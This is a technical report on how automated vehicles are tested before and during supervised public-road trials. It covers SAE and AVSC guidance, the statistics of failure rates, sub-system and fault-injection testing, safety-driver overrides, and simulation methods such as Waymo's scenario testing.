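# Testing automated vehicles before they reach public roads, and why a trained safety driver cannot replace those tests

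## The two questions asked before an automated vehicle is tested on public roads

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors, computers and software can do the driving. Companies develop these vehicles largely by running an unfinished version of the system, watching where it goes wrong, changing the software and running it again. Eventually they need to do this on ordinary streets, among pedestrians and other drivers who have not agreed to take part. While the system is unfinished, a trained person normally sits at the wheel, ready to brake or steer.

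Before testing an automated vehicle on public roads, its developer has to establish whether the safety driver is fit to oversee it and whether the vehicle drives well enough for anyone to oversee it safely. Both questions concern the risk of a crash during a test, so a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the other. But they require different evidence. A clean driving record, a written exam and hours beside an instructor help to show whether the driver is fit, but not whether the software will recognise a cyclist at dusk.

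### The system, the prototype and the supervisor

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without relying on a person to watch the road. The driving task here means steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), from the standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels. It is the newest edition of the document engineers know as J3016, and is dated 20 September 2026. At Level 1 the system helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both. The driver has to supervise it continually at either level. A Level 3 system drives by itself under defined conditions, but a human has to take over after an alert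 or an evident vehicle malfunction. A Level 4 system also drives only under limited conditions, but safety no longer depends on a human taking over. A Level 5 system can drive in all conditions in which humans can. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). Older documents call these three levels conditional, high and full driving automation, the names used in the 2021 edition.

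Both editions of SAE J3016 define each level by the roles the designers intend for the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Similarly, a Level 4 prototype that regularly runs red lights is still a Level 4 prototype. The label is therefore no evidence that the vehicle drives well, and SAE states that J3016 is not a safety standard.

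The operational design domain (ODD) is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as the streets of one district in daylight and dry weather. A prototype ADS is one still under development, and its engineers expect it to fail at times. SAE calls the person who watches it and takes over when needed an in-vehicle fallback test driver. Most people say safety driver, but this report uses the term supervisor.

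A Level 4 car is designed to drive without a supervisor, but a prototype has one during testing because the test is meant to check whether that design works. When SAE International first issued guidance on such tests in 2015, its committee assumed human supervision even for Level 5 prototypes. The supervisor's job is also harder than that of the eventual owner of a Level 3 car, who may wait for an alert or an evident malfunction. A prototype can have a silent failure, which gives no warning, so the supervisor has to notice the error unaided.

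### The division in the industry's own documents

The clearest statement that these are separate questions comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme run by an SAE affiliate. In November 2019 it published a guide to selecting, training and overseeing supervisors (AVSC, 2019; document AVSC00001201911). Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber ATG contributed to it. An Uber ATG test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the year before. The guide covers people inside the vehicle who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 systems on public roads. It does not cover Level 1 and 2 driver-assistance systems or Level 3 systems.

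AVSC asks readers to treat the guide as operational requirements for supervisors, although following it is voluntary. AVSC states that the guide "does not address ADS behaviors or reliability" and that developers should evaluate these by sub-system testing, computer simulation and controlled track testing before they operate vehicles on public roads. The guide does not specify how much testing is enough or what result would count as a pass.

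The guide does briefly discuss the vehicle. AVSC's daily preparations include confirming that component, integration and regression tests have passed after a software update or new hardware. (A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.) The crew should also receive a list of the system's known limitations. Both items depend on results already obtained elsewhere.

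Trainee supervisors spend time on a closed course with the ADS running. AVSC describes scripted exercises in which the instructors already know what the ADS will do. Trainees learn a good deal from these exercises, which can look like vehicle testing, but engineers learn little about the car.

SAE's own guidance on road tests, J3018, is older and has a wider scope. When SAE International issued it in March 2015, no safety guidelines for road-testing prototypes existed. It covered Levels 3 to 5 and left out closed-course and component testing because a prototype suitable for public roads "is presumed to have already passed laboratory and/or closed-course testing". Read literally, "and/or" means that either kind of test would be enough, whereas AVSC named three kinds and joined them with "and".

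In the September 2019 edition, SAE International said more about how a prototype should be developed. The committee now assumed that developers had used a systems engineering approach, such as the V-model, which pairs each design step with a testing step. It also assumed a recognised process for finding and reducing hazards, such as ISO 26262, the international standard on dangers from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. All experimental software added to the car was to have monitoring or self-diagnosis for its safety-critical functions, and developers were to verify before road testing that these safeguards worked.

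Fifteen months later, SAE International incorporated the content of the AVSC guide into *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), the December 2020 edition of J3018. It also raised J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The new edition still assumed a systematic development process, but it referred to any recognised system safety process instead of ISO 26262. It also allowed system-level methods as an alternative to monitoring and self-diagnosis, such as shadow mode, in which the software computes what it would do while something else controls the car.

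The 2020 scope still covers Levels 3 to 5, so a company testing a Level 3 prototype will find guidance for its supervisors here but not in the AVSC guide. It still excludes closed-course testing and component testing. It also excludes simulation, except for training people, and remote supervision, which the committee thought too little was known about.

A committee writing about road testing can reasonably leave the earlier tests to other documents, but presuming that a prototype has passed those tests does not require anyone to show the results. AVSC offers its guide to American states as a source of questions for companies that want to test there. An official who asked only those questions would learn a lot about hiring, exams and rest breaks, but could still approve a car whose braking for pedestrians nobody had checked.

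Neither document seems to have changed since. In September 2026, SAE's catalogue still listed the original 8 November 2019 version of the supervisor guide, AVSC (2019). The German standards retailer DIN Media still listed the December 2020 edition of SAE International's J3018 as current in May 2026.

Two newer documents are about the people who supervise or assist automated vehicles. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, sets out a procedure for certifying supervisors' skills. In August, AVSC (2026) announced guidance on training remote assistants, the staff who support Level 4 and 5 vehicles from a distance.

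The question about the vehicle itself has more than one part, and AVSC has published separately on it. According to ANSI's *SAE Publishes Best Practice Guidance on Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance* (2021), one AVSC document gives manufacturers a framework for evaluating behavioural competencies, roughly the things a vehicle must be able to do in traffic. A later one deals with whether the normal driving of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle matches that of a responsible human. The trade site AutoVision News pointed out that this later document deliberately leaves out how the vehicle responds when equipment fails.

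### Behaviour and reliability

AVSC says the guide does not cover ADS behaviour or reliability. Behaviour is what the system does in a given traffic situation. Reliability is how rarely it fails, which engineers state as a failure rate per mile, hour or encounter under specified conditions.

Suppose a test car detects a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at a crossing, slows down and stops. This observation of its behaviour is useful because it shows that the car can yield in this situation. But it does almost nothing to confirm or refute a claim about the car's reliability, such as that over a long period it fails to yield once in every 10,000 crossings. A car with this failure rate would pass a single trial 99.99% of the time and complete a hundred trials without a mistake about 99% of the time.

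Whether one failure in 10,000 encounters is rare depends on how many encounters the cars have. If each car in an imaginary fleet of 20 test cars meets pedestrians at 50 crossings a day, the fleet has 1,000 such encounters daily, and one of the cars fails to yield every ten days on average. Each time, the supervisor or the pedestrian has to catch the error.

The two ideas connect through a simple sum. For every kind of situation, take how often the car meets it per mile and multiply by the probability that the car fails in it. Add up the results and the total is the failure rate per mile:

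failure rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where f is the frequency of a situation and p the probability of failure in it.

Very different faults can contribute equally to this total. One car might always mishandle a certain kind of roadworks, which it meets once in 1,000 miles. Another might meet an ordinary junction every mile and mishandle one in 1,000 of them. Both fail once per 1,000 miles. Engineers can expose the first fault in a single track trial, provided that somebody thinks of staging those roadworks. The second could occur at any junction, but most test programmes that stop at a few dozen runs will miss it. Behavioural tests are good at finding the first kind of fault. To find the second kind, engineers have little choice but to count failures over a large number of runs.

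### How many clean trials it takes

Under the statistical rule of three, a system that completes n independent, representative trials without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The derivation is short. Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial. The probability of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the probability of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the limit lies where

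(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate would produce an average of three failures in n trials, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%.

A hundred clean crossings therefore put the failure rate below about 3%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean crossings, which the imaginary fleet would take a month to collect. The approximation is inaccurate for a single trial, but under the exact formula, one correct stop rules out only failure rates above 95%.

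The same arithmetic holds for distance if failures occur independently and at a constant rate. To show a rate below one failure per million miles, a developer needs to drive about three million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer who wanted to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs about 47,000 crossings in total, with no further failure.

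The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A car that never fails and a car that fails at just under that rate can produce the same clean record. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean record would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this car's rate is below the limit.

Most of the difficulty in applying the rule is in making the trials independent and representative. If a computer replays one identical crossing 30,000 times and the software responds identically each time, the developer has only one independent trial. Thirty thousand varied crossings on a dry track at noon are better, but they don't show how the software performs in rain at night. Changes to the software raise a similar problem. Strictly, the count applies only to the version tested, and a developer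 who carries it over to the next version must argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. Prototypes change often, so a developer may never have a long record for the software that is actually in the car.

It follows that no realistic number of track runs can prove a very low failure rate, and developers go on the road partly to collect the encounters that they cannot get elsewhere. What they can do beforehand is find the faults that a few well-chosen trials would reveal, and establish that failures are rare enough for supervision to be workable. AVSC's three kinds of test come first for that reason. China's new mandatory standard, as reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, likewise requires manufacturers to carry out simulation, closed-track and on-road testing during development. Each stage answers a different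 question about the vehicle:

| Stage | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sub-system testing | Does each sensor, program and control do its own job, and what happens when one of them breaks? |
| Computer simulation | What does the driving software do across a great many scenarios, including those too rare or too dangerous to stage? |
| Controlled track testing | Does the complete vehicle, with real sensors, brakes and tyres, do the same in the physical world? |
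| Supervised testing on public roads | How does the vehicle cope with traffic that nobody scripted, and how often does it fail there? |

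## Testing sensors, software and controls separately

Sub-system testing checks each part of the ADS separately. Data moves through the parts in a fixed order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of nearby objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction software estimates where the objects will go, planning software picks a path and speed for the car, and control software converts the plan into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. Some designs merge steps. An end-to-end system, for example, uses a single learned model to turn camera images into steering commands.

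Engineers can break this chain at any point, supply an input whose correct answer they know, and compare the output with that answer.

| Part | What goes into the test | What engineers measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Targets at known distances, in clear air and in rain, glare or dirt | Range, accuracy, delay | An object leaves no trace in the data, or the data arrives late |
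| Perception | Recorded sensor data in which people have labelled the objects | Objects found, false objects, errors in position and speed | The software misses a cyclist or reports an obstacle in an empty lane |
| Prediction | Recorded movements of road users, cut off at some moment | Distance between predicted and actual positions seconds later | A pedestrian whom the software expected to wait steps out |
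| Planning | A list of objects, correct or deliberately corrupted | Clearance from objects, broken traffic rules | The path runs through an occupied space |
| Control | A planned path | Deviation from the path and the planned speed | The steering oscillates, or braking starts late |
| Brakes and steering | Computer commands, and a person's input at the pedals or wheel | Response time and force | The car ignores a command, or ignores the person |

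### Tests on recorded data

Perception is the hardest part to test. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) matched each part of the chain with a way of validating it. He considered ordinary software validation enough for the control software and the interface to the vehicle, but for machine learning he put three question marks. Koopman and Wagner (2016) point out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that a learned detector has training examples in place of written requirements, so testers have no list to check off.

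Engineers compare the detector's output with labelled recordings. Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, in which the American developer of self-driving trucks describes its own methods, gives a typical example. After a truck encounters debris in its lane, specialists label the debris in the recording, and engineers run each new version of the perception software on the same footage. The test is cheap, exactly repeatable and puts nobody at risk.

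A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and testers count the box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. One common benchmark requires at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a missed object can mean that the car does not brake when it should, and a false one can make it brake for no reason. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by changing the confidence score required to report an object, but this increases the other kind.

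Neither score depends on which objects the detector missed, so missing a parked car behind the vehicle counts as much as missing a child in front of it. *EPSM* (2025) therefore proposes weighting errors by how critical they are and how severe a resulting crash would be. Location also affects the harm an error does. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a perception failure of a given probability does more harm on the open road than at an intersection when the car is driving fast, but less when it is driving slowly.

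Developers also test planning software on recorded drives. Aurora compares the path its software would have chosen with what an expert driver did. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the software's output does not affect the recording. If the software brakes earlier than the driver did, the traffic behind still moves as it was recorded, and if it steers slightly wrong, the next image still comes from the correct position in the lane. In closed-loop testing, the software's output changes what it receives next, so small errors can build up.

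### Software tests and deliberately bad inputs

A unit test gives one small piece of software a fixed input and checks the output. For example, a function that computes braking distance should return 10 metres for a speed of 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. An integration test joins two or more pieces and checks that they work together correctly. Suppose the perception software labels each object with the time the camera took the image, but the planner treats that label as the time the message arrived. Both pieces can pass all their unit tests, but if the message arrives 0.2 seconds after the image was taken, the planner will place a car moving at 10 metres per second two metres from its true position.

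These tests mostly use sensible inputs. Koopman and Wagner recommend adding nonsensical ones, such as a value that is not a number, corrupted lidar data, or a message altered while crossing the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units. At a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre, this kind of testing exposed software that accepted out-of-date measurements, failed when the clock jumped backwards, or ran out of memory on large images. Koopman describes one case in which an infinite joint angle made a robot windmill unsafely. Koopman and Wagner report that the method often finds defects that extensive field testing has missed, though they give no count.

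Some planners generate random candidate paths and choose the best, which makes a failure hard to reproduce. Engineers can use the same random numbers in every run of a unit test. In a complete vehicle, tiny differences in the starting conditions may still change the path, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the vehicle would pass it again.

### Real computers with simulated signals

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers put the vehicle's real computers on a bench and feed them simulated signals. The computers' commands go back into the simulation, which updates the car's speed and position and generates the next signals. Software that ran well on an office machine may be too slow on the vehicle's computers. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly three metres during an extra delay of 0.2 seconds.

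The bench is also a good place to cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a rig with a real electronic control unit, a CAN bus, a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers first record a fault-free "golden run", then inject a fault, such as multiplying the speed sensor's reading by the wrong factor. They compare the resulting torque, engine speed and vehicle motion with those from the golden run.

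*Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) describes a similar rig, on which engineers choose the type of each fault, its location and when it begins. The fault types include a frozen reading, a constant offset, a slow drift, a delay and lost data. Monitoring software can notice lost data fairly easily, but drift is harder to detect because each reading looks plausible beside the one before. *FaultGene* (2026) extends the method to the computers that drive the vehicle. Its test rig delays the timestamps on sensor data, misaligns sensors, and flips individual bits inside the main and graphics processors to see whether the error dies out or reaches the driving commands.

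A hardware-in-the-loop test cannot find an error in the simulation itself. If the simulated brakes respond faster than the real ones, a system that brakes too late can still pass.

### Faults, and poor performance without a fault

To decide which faults to inject, engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list the dangerous things the vehicle could do, such as braking fully on a motorway for no reason, and work back to their possible causes. Two international standards cover different causes.

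ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns dangers that arise without a malfunction, because the design is inadequate for the situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way.

If an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian at night, the cause determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers the failure if a loose connector cut off the camera's signal. ISO 21448 covers it if the camera and software worked as designed but could not distinguish a dark coat from a dark road. Engineers look for the first cause by injecting faults, such as disconnecting components or corrupting signals. This does not test for the second cause, because a system with no faults will fail again in the same conditions. Engineers need to look for it by varying the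 coats, backgrounds and lighting.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the people involved could avoid it, which the standard calls controllability. A worse rating calls for more rigorous development and testing. Koopman and Wagner suggest that a fully autonomous car may have no controllability, and ask how much credit a developer can take for "the proverbial 'big red button'". A supervised prototype has a safety driver who can act, so its developer can claim some credit for controllability. Koopman gives three conditions for relying on that driver: the driver is alert, there is time to respond, and disengagement works. Testing parts separately can settle only whether disengagement works.

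### The controls the supervisor depends on

However well trained the safety driver is, pressing the brake helps only if the car responds. In Aurora's vehicles, the safety driver takes control by using the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. A separate button disconnects the automated driving system from the vehicle. Aurora explains this design but gives no measurements of how quickly or reliably it works.

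A useful bench test would start with the ADS commanding the wrong thing, such as hard acceleration, while a machine presses the brake pedal with a known force. Engineers would record the force needed, the delay before the ADS releases control, and whether steering, accelerator and brakes all return to the safety driver at the same time. At 50 km/h, every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres of travel. They would then repeat the test with the ADS computer frozen, its power cut, or its last command repeating endlessly. These repeats matter because the safety driver is most likely to need the override when something else has already gone wrong, and a disengage button that only sends a request to the ADS computer will not work if that computer is frozen.

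An override that is too sensitive is also dangerous. If a knee against the wheel triggers it, the ADS may stop driving without the supervisor realizing. Testers therefore need to check how the override responds to accidental touches as well as deliberate ones.

On a closed site, people outside the vehicle can have their own way to stop it. In the project described in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), track marshals had a radio emergency stop that could halt a prototype immediately.

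Even when an override works perfectly, the supervisor needs time to react, so some developers limit what the ADS can command. Aurora limits steering to prevent rollovers and unintended lane departures, and braking to prevent skids, jackknifing and collisions from behind. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate a moves ½at² in t seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, a wrong steering command moves the car four metres sideways in two seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. With a limit of 0.5 metres per second squared, it moves the car one metre.

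Such limits, which stop a system from braking hard by mistake, may also stop it from braking hard for a pedestrian. Uber ATG made a similar tradeoff when it disabled emergency braking in its test cars while they were under computer control. Engineers should test that the limits hold when the software issues a command that exceeds them, and establish which real emergencies the limited car can no longer handle alone.

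The supervisor also has to know whether the ADS is driving. Aurora's trucks have a light bar that shows white when the system is not ready, blue when it is ready, green when it is driving and red when it has a fault and the operator must take over. The system also plays sounds when it engages, disengages, fails to engage or needs the operator to take over. To test these signals, engineers can inject each fault that should raise an alert and measure how long the alert takes. They should also crash the computer that controls the display, because a light that stays green after the ADS has failed misleads the operator, which is worse than showing no light. Aurora's trucks raise an alert when the ADS stops sending data to the vehicle, which should catch this case if the alert runs on separate equipment.

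Testing whether people notice and understand an alert requires trials with people. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) describes a driving simulator for this purpose, with simultaneous sounds and visual messages and a takeover button on the wheel. But even a clear alert cannot help when the system does not detect its own failure. Fault monitoring can report a dead camera, but it gives no warning when a working detector overlooks a pedestrian.

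All these controls depend on the car underneath. Most prototypes are production cars with extra computers, which often share a network with the original brakes and steering. On a CAN bus, for example, a module that sends too many high-priority messages can delay messages from other modules. In J3018, SAE International advises developers who add hardware or software without following the vehicle manufacturer's specifications to check that the additions do not interfere with the base vehicle. They should also analyse and test every interface between production and development parts. The analysis should include failure modes and effects, which means that engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what each failure does to the rest of the car. SAE International also wants a qualified person to assess the risk before anybody tunes the ADS software during a road test.

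### Why good parts do not prove a good whole

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If every miss were independent of the last, the probability of ten misses in a row would be

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

At ten frames a second, a detector that had been running since the Big Bang would probably not have done it yet. But whatever caused the first miss, such as a dark coat or a low sun, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Let q be the probability that one miss follows another. The probability of ten misses in a row is then

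0.01 × q⁹.

With q = 0.01 the misses are independent and the answer is 10⁻²⁰ again. With q = 0.5 it is about 2 in 100,000, and with q = 0.9 about 1 in 260. If the detector misses the same pedestrians in every frame, q is 1 and the answer is 1 in 100. All these detectors have the same 1% miss rate, so testers cannot tell them apart by that rate alone.

Real detectors can miss the same object repeatedly. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and includes an example from a standard dataset in which a detector follows a car, misses it for three time steps, and then detects it again. Koopman gives examples of a person missed beside a light pole and a cyclist missed in front of a dark vehicle.

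Long gaps in detection matter because the later software can usually compensate for short ones. In the stopped-car scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software keeps tracking a detected car through brief gaps but drops it after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The hazard is therefore 14 misses in a row, whereas the usual tests score single frames. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a way to connect single-frame scores to runs of misses in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The connection has to change with the conditions because rain, for example, can cause a whole sequence of errors.

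*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of such gaps. The researchers connected Apollo, an open-source ADS, to a driving simulator and replaced its perception software with a model that produced specified errors. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while the model left that vehicle undetected for intervals of varying length. The car became more likely to avoid a collision as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps mattered much more. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when detections were infrequent.

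In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, the model detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the link between one frame and the next, so the ADS treated the person as a new object. When this happened about half the time, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, even though frame-by-frame recall would have been perfect. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the car failed even when perception made no errors, which pointed to a weakness in the planning.

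The relationship fits on one line, given by Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*:

R = DP(W + E).

A perception test measures the error that sensing and perception add to the car's picture of the objects around it. But safety depends on how the car responds, and two driving policies (the software that decides how to respond) can respond differently to the same error.

The most direct evidence comes from tests on a real car, described in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 ways of disturbing camera or lidar data, including fog, blur, glare and noise. They applied them to a recording, checked which ones could run in real time on the vehicle's own computers, and then applied those to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street at 20 km/h. One of the two systems under test steered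 directly from camera images, while the other used lidar, with separate perception, planning and control.

Results on the recording predicted failures on the road only moderately well. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.61. None of the five settings with the largest camera error on the recording was among the five worst on the road. Simulated raindrops caused a fairly large steering error on the recording, but the car completed the route even with the most severe raindrops. A high-pass image filter caused about an eighth of that error on average, but one run with it ended in a collision after 96% of the route.

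In completed lidar runs, the system kept at least 94% of vehicle detections within five metres on average. But the researchers saw vehicles disappear and reappear between frames, and suspect that this disrupted the planner. The study covers one street and one car, and its offline scores compare each system with its own undisturbed output rather than with ground truth. Even with these limits, the study is hard to read as support for approving a vehicle based on recorded data.

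The disturbances did help improve the camera system. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained it on disturbed images, it completed all 12 runs with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, glare or raindrops, while the original version completed one.

The choice of score seems to matter a great deal when testing planning software. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded data, and Bench2Drive, which uses a simulator. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no reliable relationship with driving quality in the simulator (correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A combined score for safety and progress had a strong one (0.90, p = 0.002). Eight methods is a small sample, and some still ranked differently on the two benchmarks.

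Detection scores have also correlated well with driving performance in simulation. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car, with the same planner, and drove each over 36 routes. Average precision, a standard score that combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.81 with overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. A score designed for driving had slightly higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.91.

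The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted collisions, and half their detectors were only partly trained, which widened the range of quality. Lambertenghi and colleagues kept the system fixed and used a separate recording to ask which disturbance would hurt it most. A developer can reasonably believe both that better detectors tend to crash less and that a detection score does not show how often a particular car will crash. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the scores for one detector and three days to drive it through the simulator, so it makes sense to use recorded data to discard weak detectors and test only the rest in the simulator.

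## Testing the driving software in simulation

A simulator supplies the driving software with sensor data or a list of nearby objects, moves a virtual car according to the software's commands, and calculates what the car would encounter next. Engineers can run the same near miss thousands of times overnight without putting anyone at risk. They can also run perception, planning and control together to see how a gap in detection can lead to late braking and then a crash, which they can't see by testing each part alone.

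### One simulated test

Engineers describe a simulated scenario at three levels of detail. The functional scenario is a plain description, such as a pedestrian walking out from behind a parked van in the middle of a block. The logical scenario adds ranges, for example a car speed of 30 to 50 km/h, a walking speed of 1 to 3 metres per second, and a gap of 5 to 60 metres when the pedestrian appears. The concrete scenario fixes every value so that anyone can run it again.

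The most detailed public account of how to choose test scenarios comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how its engineers combine types of road user, manoeuvre and road feature, drop the combinations that cannot occur in the ODD, and check the rest against crash records, dashcam footage and recordings from Waymo's own cars. When the company moved from the suburbs of Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians. The engineers added scenarios in which pedestrians break out of a crowd, and one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

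Nobody can try every combination of values, since ten variables with ten settings each already give ten billion concrete scenarios. Waymo therefore picks representative cases and avoids running many tests of cases that any competent driver would pass or that no driver could. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs about 18 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 60 metres away, almost any working system will stop in time, and at 5 metres none will, so the informative runs are between those distances. The French transport ministry's guide, DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), recommends drawing some values at random, because a developer who knows the test cases can tune the software to them.

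The simulator repeats a short cycle. It computes what the sensors would measure, passes this to the automated driving system, applies the resulting commands to a model of the car's brakes, tyres and steering, and moves the other road users. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a correct list of objects, which is faster but assumes perfect perception. Waymo mostly uses sensor data that its staff recorded on a test track, and increasingly data from sensor models. Its simulator doesn't run in real time, so the software could appear to react faster than it does in the car. To prevent this, engineers delay each software module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road.

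The simulation also needs rules for how other road users react. If the simulated pedestrian always stops when a car approaches, an ADS that never brakes will pass. Simulated drivers can also be unrealistically aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. Drivers in the real crashes braked harder as the collision approached, while those in crashes from two earlier generators mostly accelerated into the conflict. An ADS that fails against these simulated drivers may have no fault that matters in real traffic.

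Finally, engineers score the run. Waymo counts collisions and serious injury events, which it defines by the predicted probability of a serious injury. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo also runs the same scenario with a model of a sober human driver whose eyes are on the danger. The ADS has to do at least as well as this model on both measures in each of 35 groups of conflicts, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad ones with pedestrians. The test set for San Francisco and Phoenix held over 13,000 scenarios, and the software passed. Kusano and colleagues report the pass but not the collision counts behind it.

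Engineers still have to interpret the scores. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo's engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since it still met the criterion, changed nothing. They may well have been right, but they were assessing their own company's product.

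### Replay, shadow mode and closed-loop simulation

The test just described is closed-loop. Open-loop replay of recorded drives, described earlier, is cheaper and works well for checking whether an update has broken something, but the recorded traffic does not react to what the new software does.

In a recorded drive, a car might follow 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared where the original driver did not, the replayed car drives through the simulated one after about 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) notes that replayed vehicles seem more aggressive for this reason. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the same overlap in simulations of what would have followed a supervisor's intervention. When it occurs, engineers also have to simulate the other driver.

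Replay can also hide a failure. If a cyclist in the recording slowed down to let the car go first, he will slow down in the replay too, even when the software being tested drives the car at him so fast that on a real road he would have swerved in fright.

Shadow mode, in which the software runs while a person drives, has the same limit. It provides real sensor data, current traffic and the occasional rare event, and engineers can log every pedestrian the software missed and every moment when it would have braked and the driver did not. But the ADS does not control the car. If it would have drifted towards the kerb, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the drift never builds up. A person drove every mile logged in shadow mode, so a developer cannot put a million crash-free miles into the rule of three as if the ADS had driven them.

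Closed-loop simulation removes this limit, but everything that happens after the car leaves the recorded path comes from a model of how people drive and walk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states the company's position that neither simulation nor driving alone can support a confident decision that a vehicle is ready.

### From simulated failures to a failure rate

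To calculate a car's failure rate on the road, engineers multiply how often it encounters each scenario by its probability of failing in that scenario, then add the results, as described earlier. A pass rate over a set of scenarios is not enough because it doesn't account for how often the car encounters each one.

Assume that a test car meets a pedestrian crossing in mid-block once every 500 miles, and that the software fails in 2 of 10,000 simulated crossings. This scenario then contributes

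1/500 × 2/10,000 = 1/2,500,000,

or one failure per 2.5 million miles. Now assume that the simulator hides perception errors, and that the true figure is 20 failures in 10,000. The rate becomes one per 250,000 miles. If a fleet of 20 test cars drives 4,000 miles a day between them, the developer expects a failure in about 21 months and gets one in about two.

The estimate is also subject to random error. Two failures in 10,000 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one failure per 690,000 miles to one per 21 million. More runs will narrow that range and make the developer more certain of the estimate, but they won't correct the tenfold error from the hidden perception faults, because every run has the same defect.

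The frequency matters as much as the probability. If the same car, with the same software, moves to a district where people cross mid-block eight times as often, the 2.5 million miles fall to about 310,000. Kusano and colleagues deliberately attach no frequencies to their scenarios, so their test can show that the ADS handles a broad set of conflicts at least as well as an attentive driver, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

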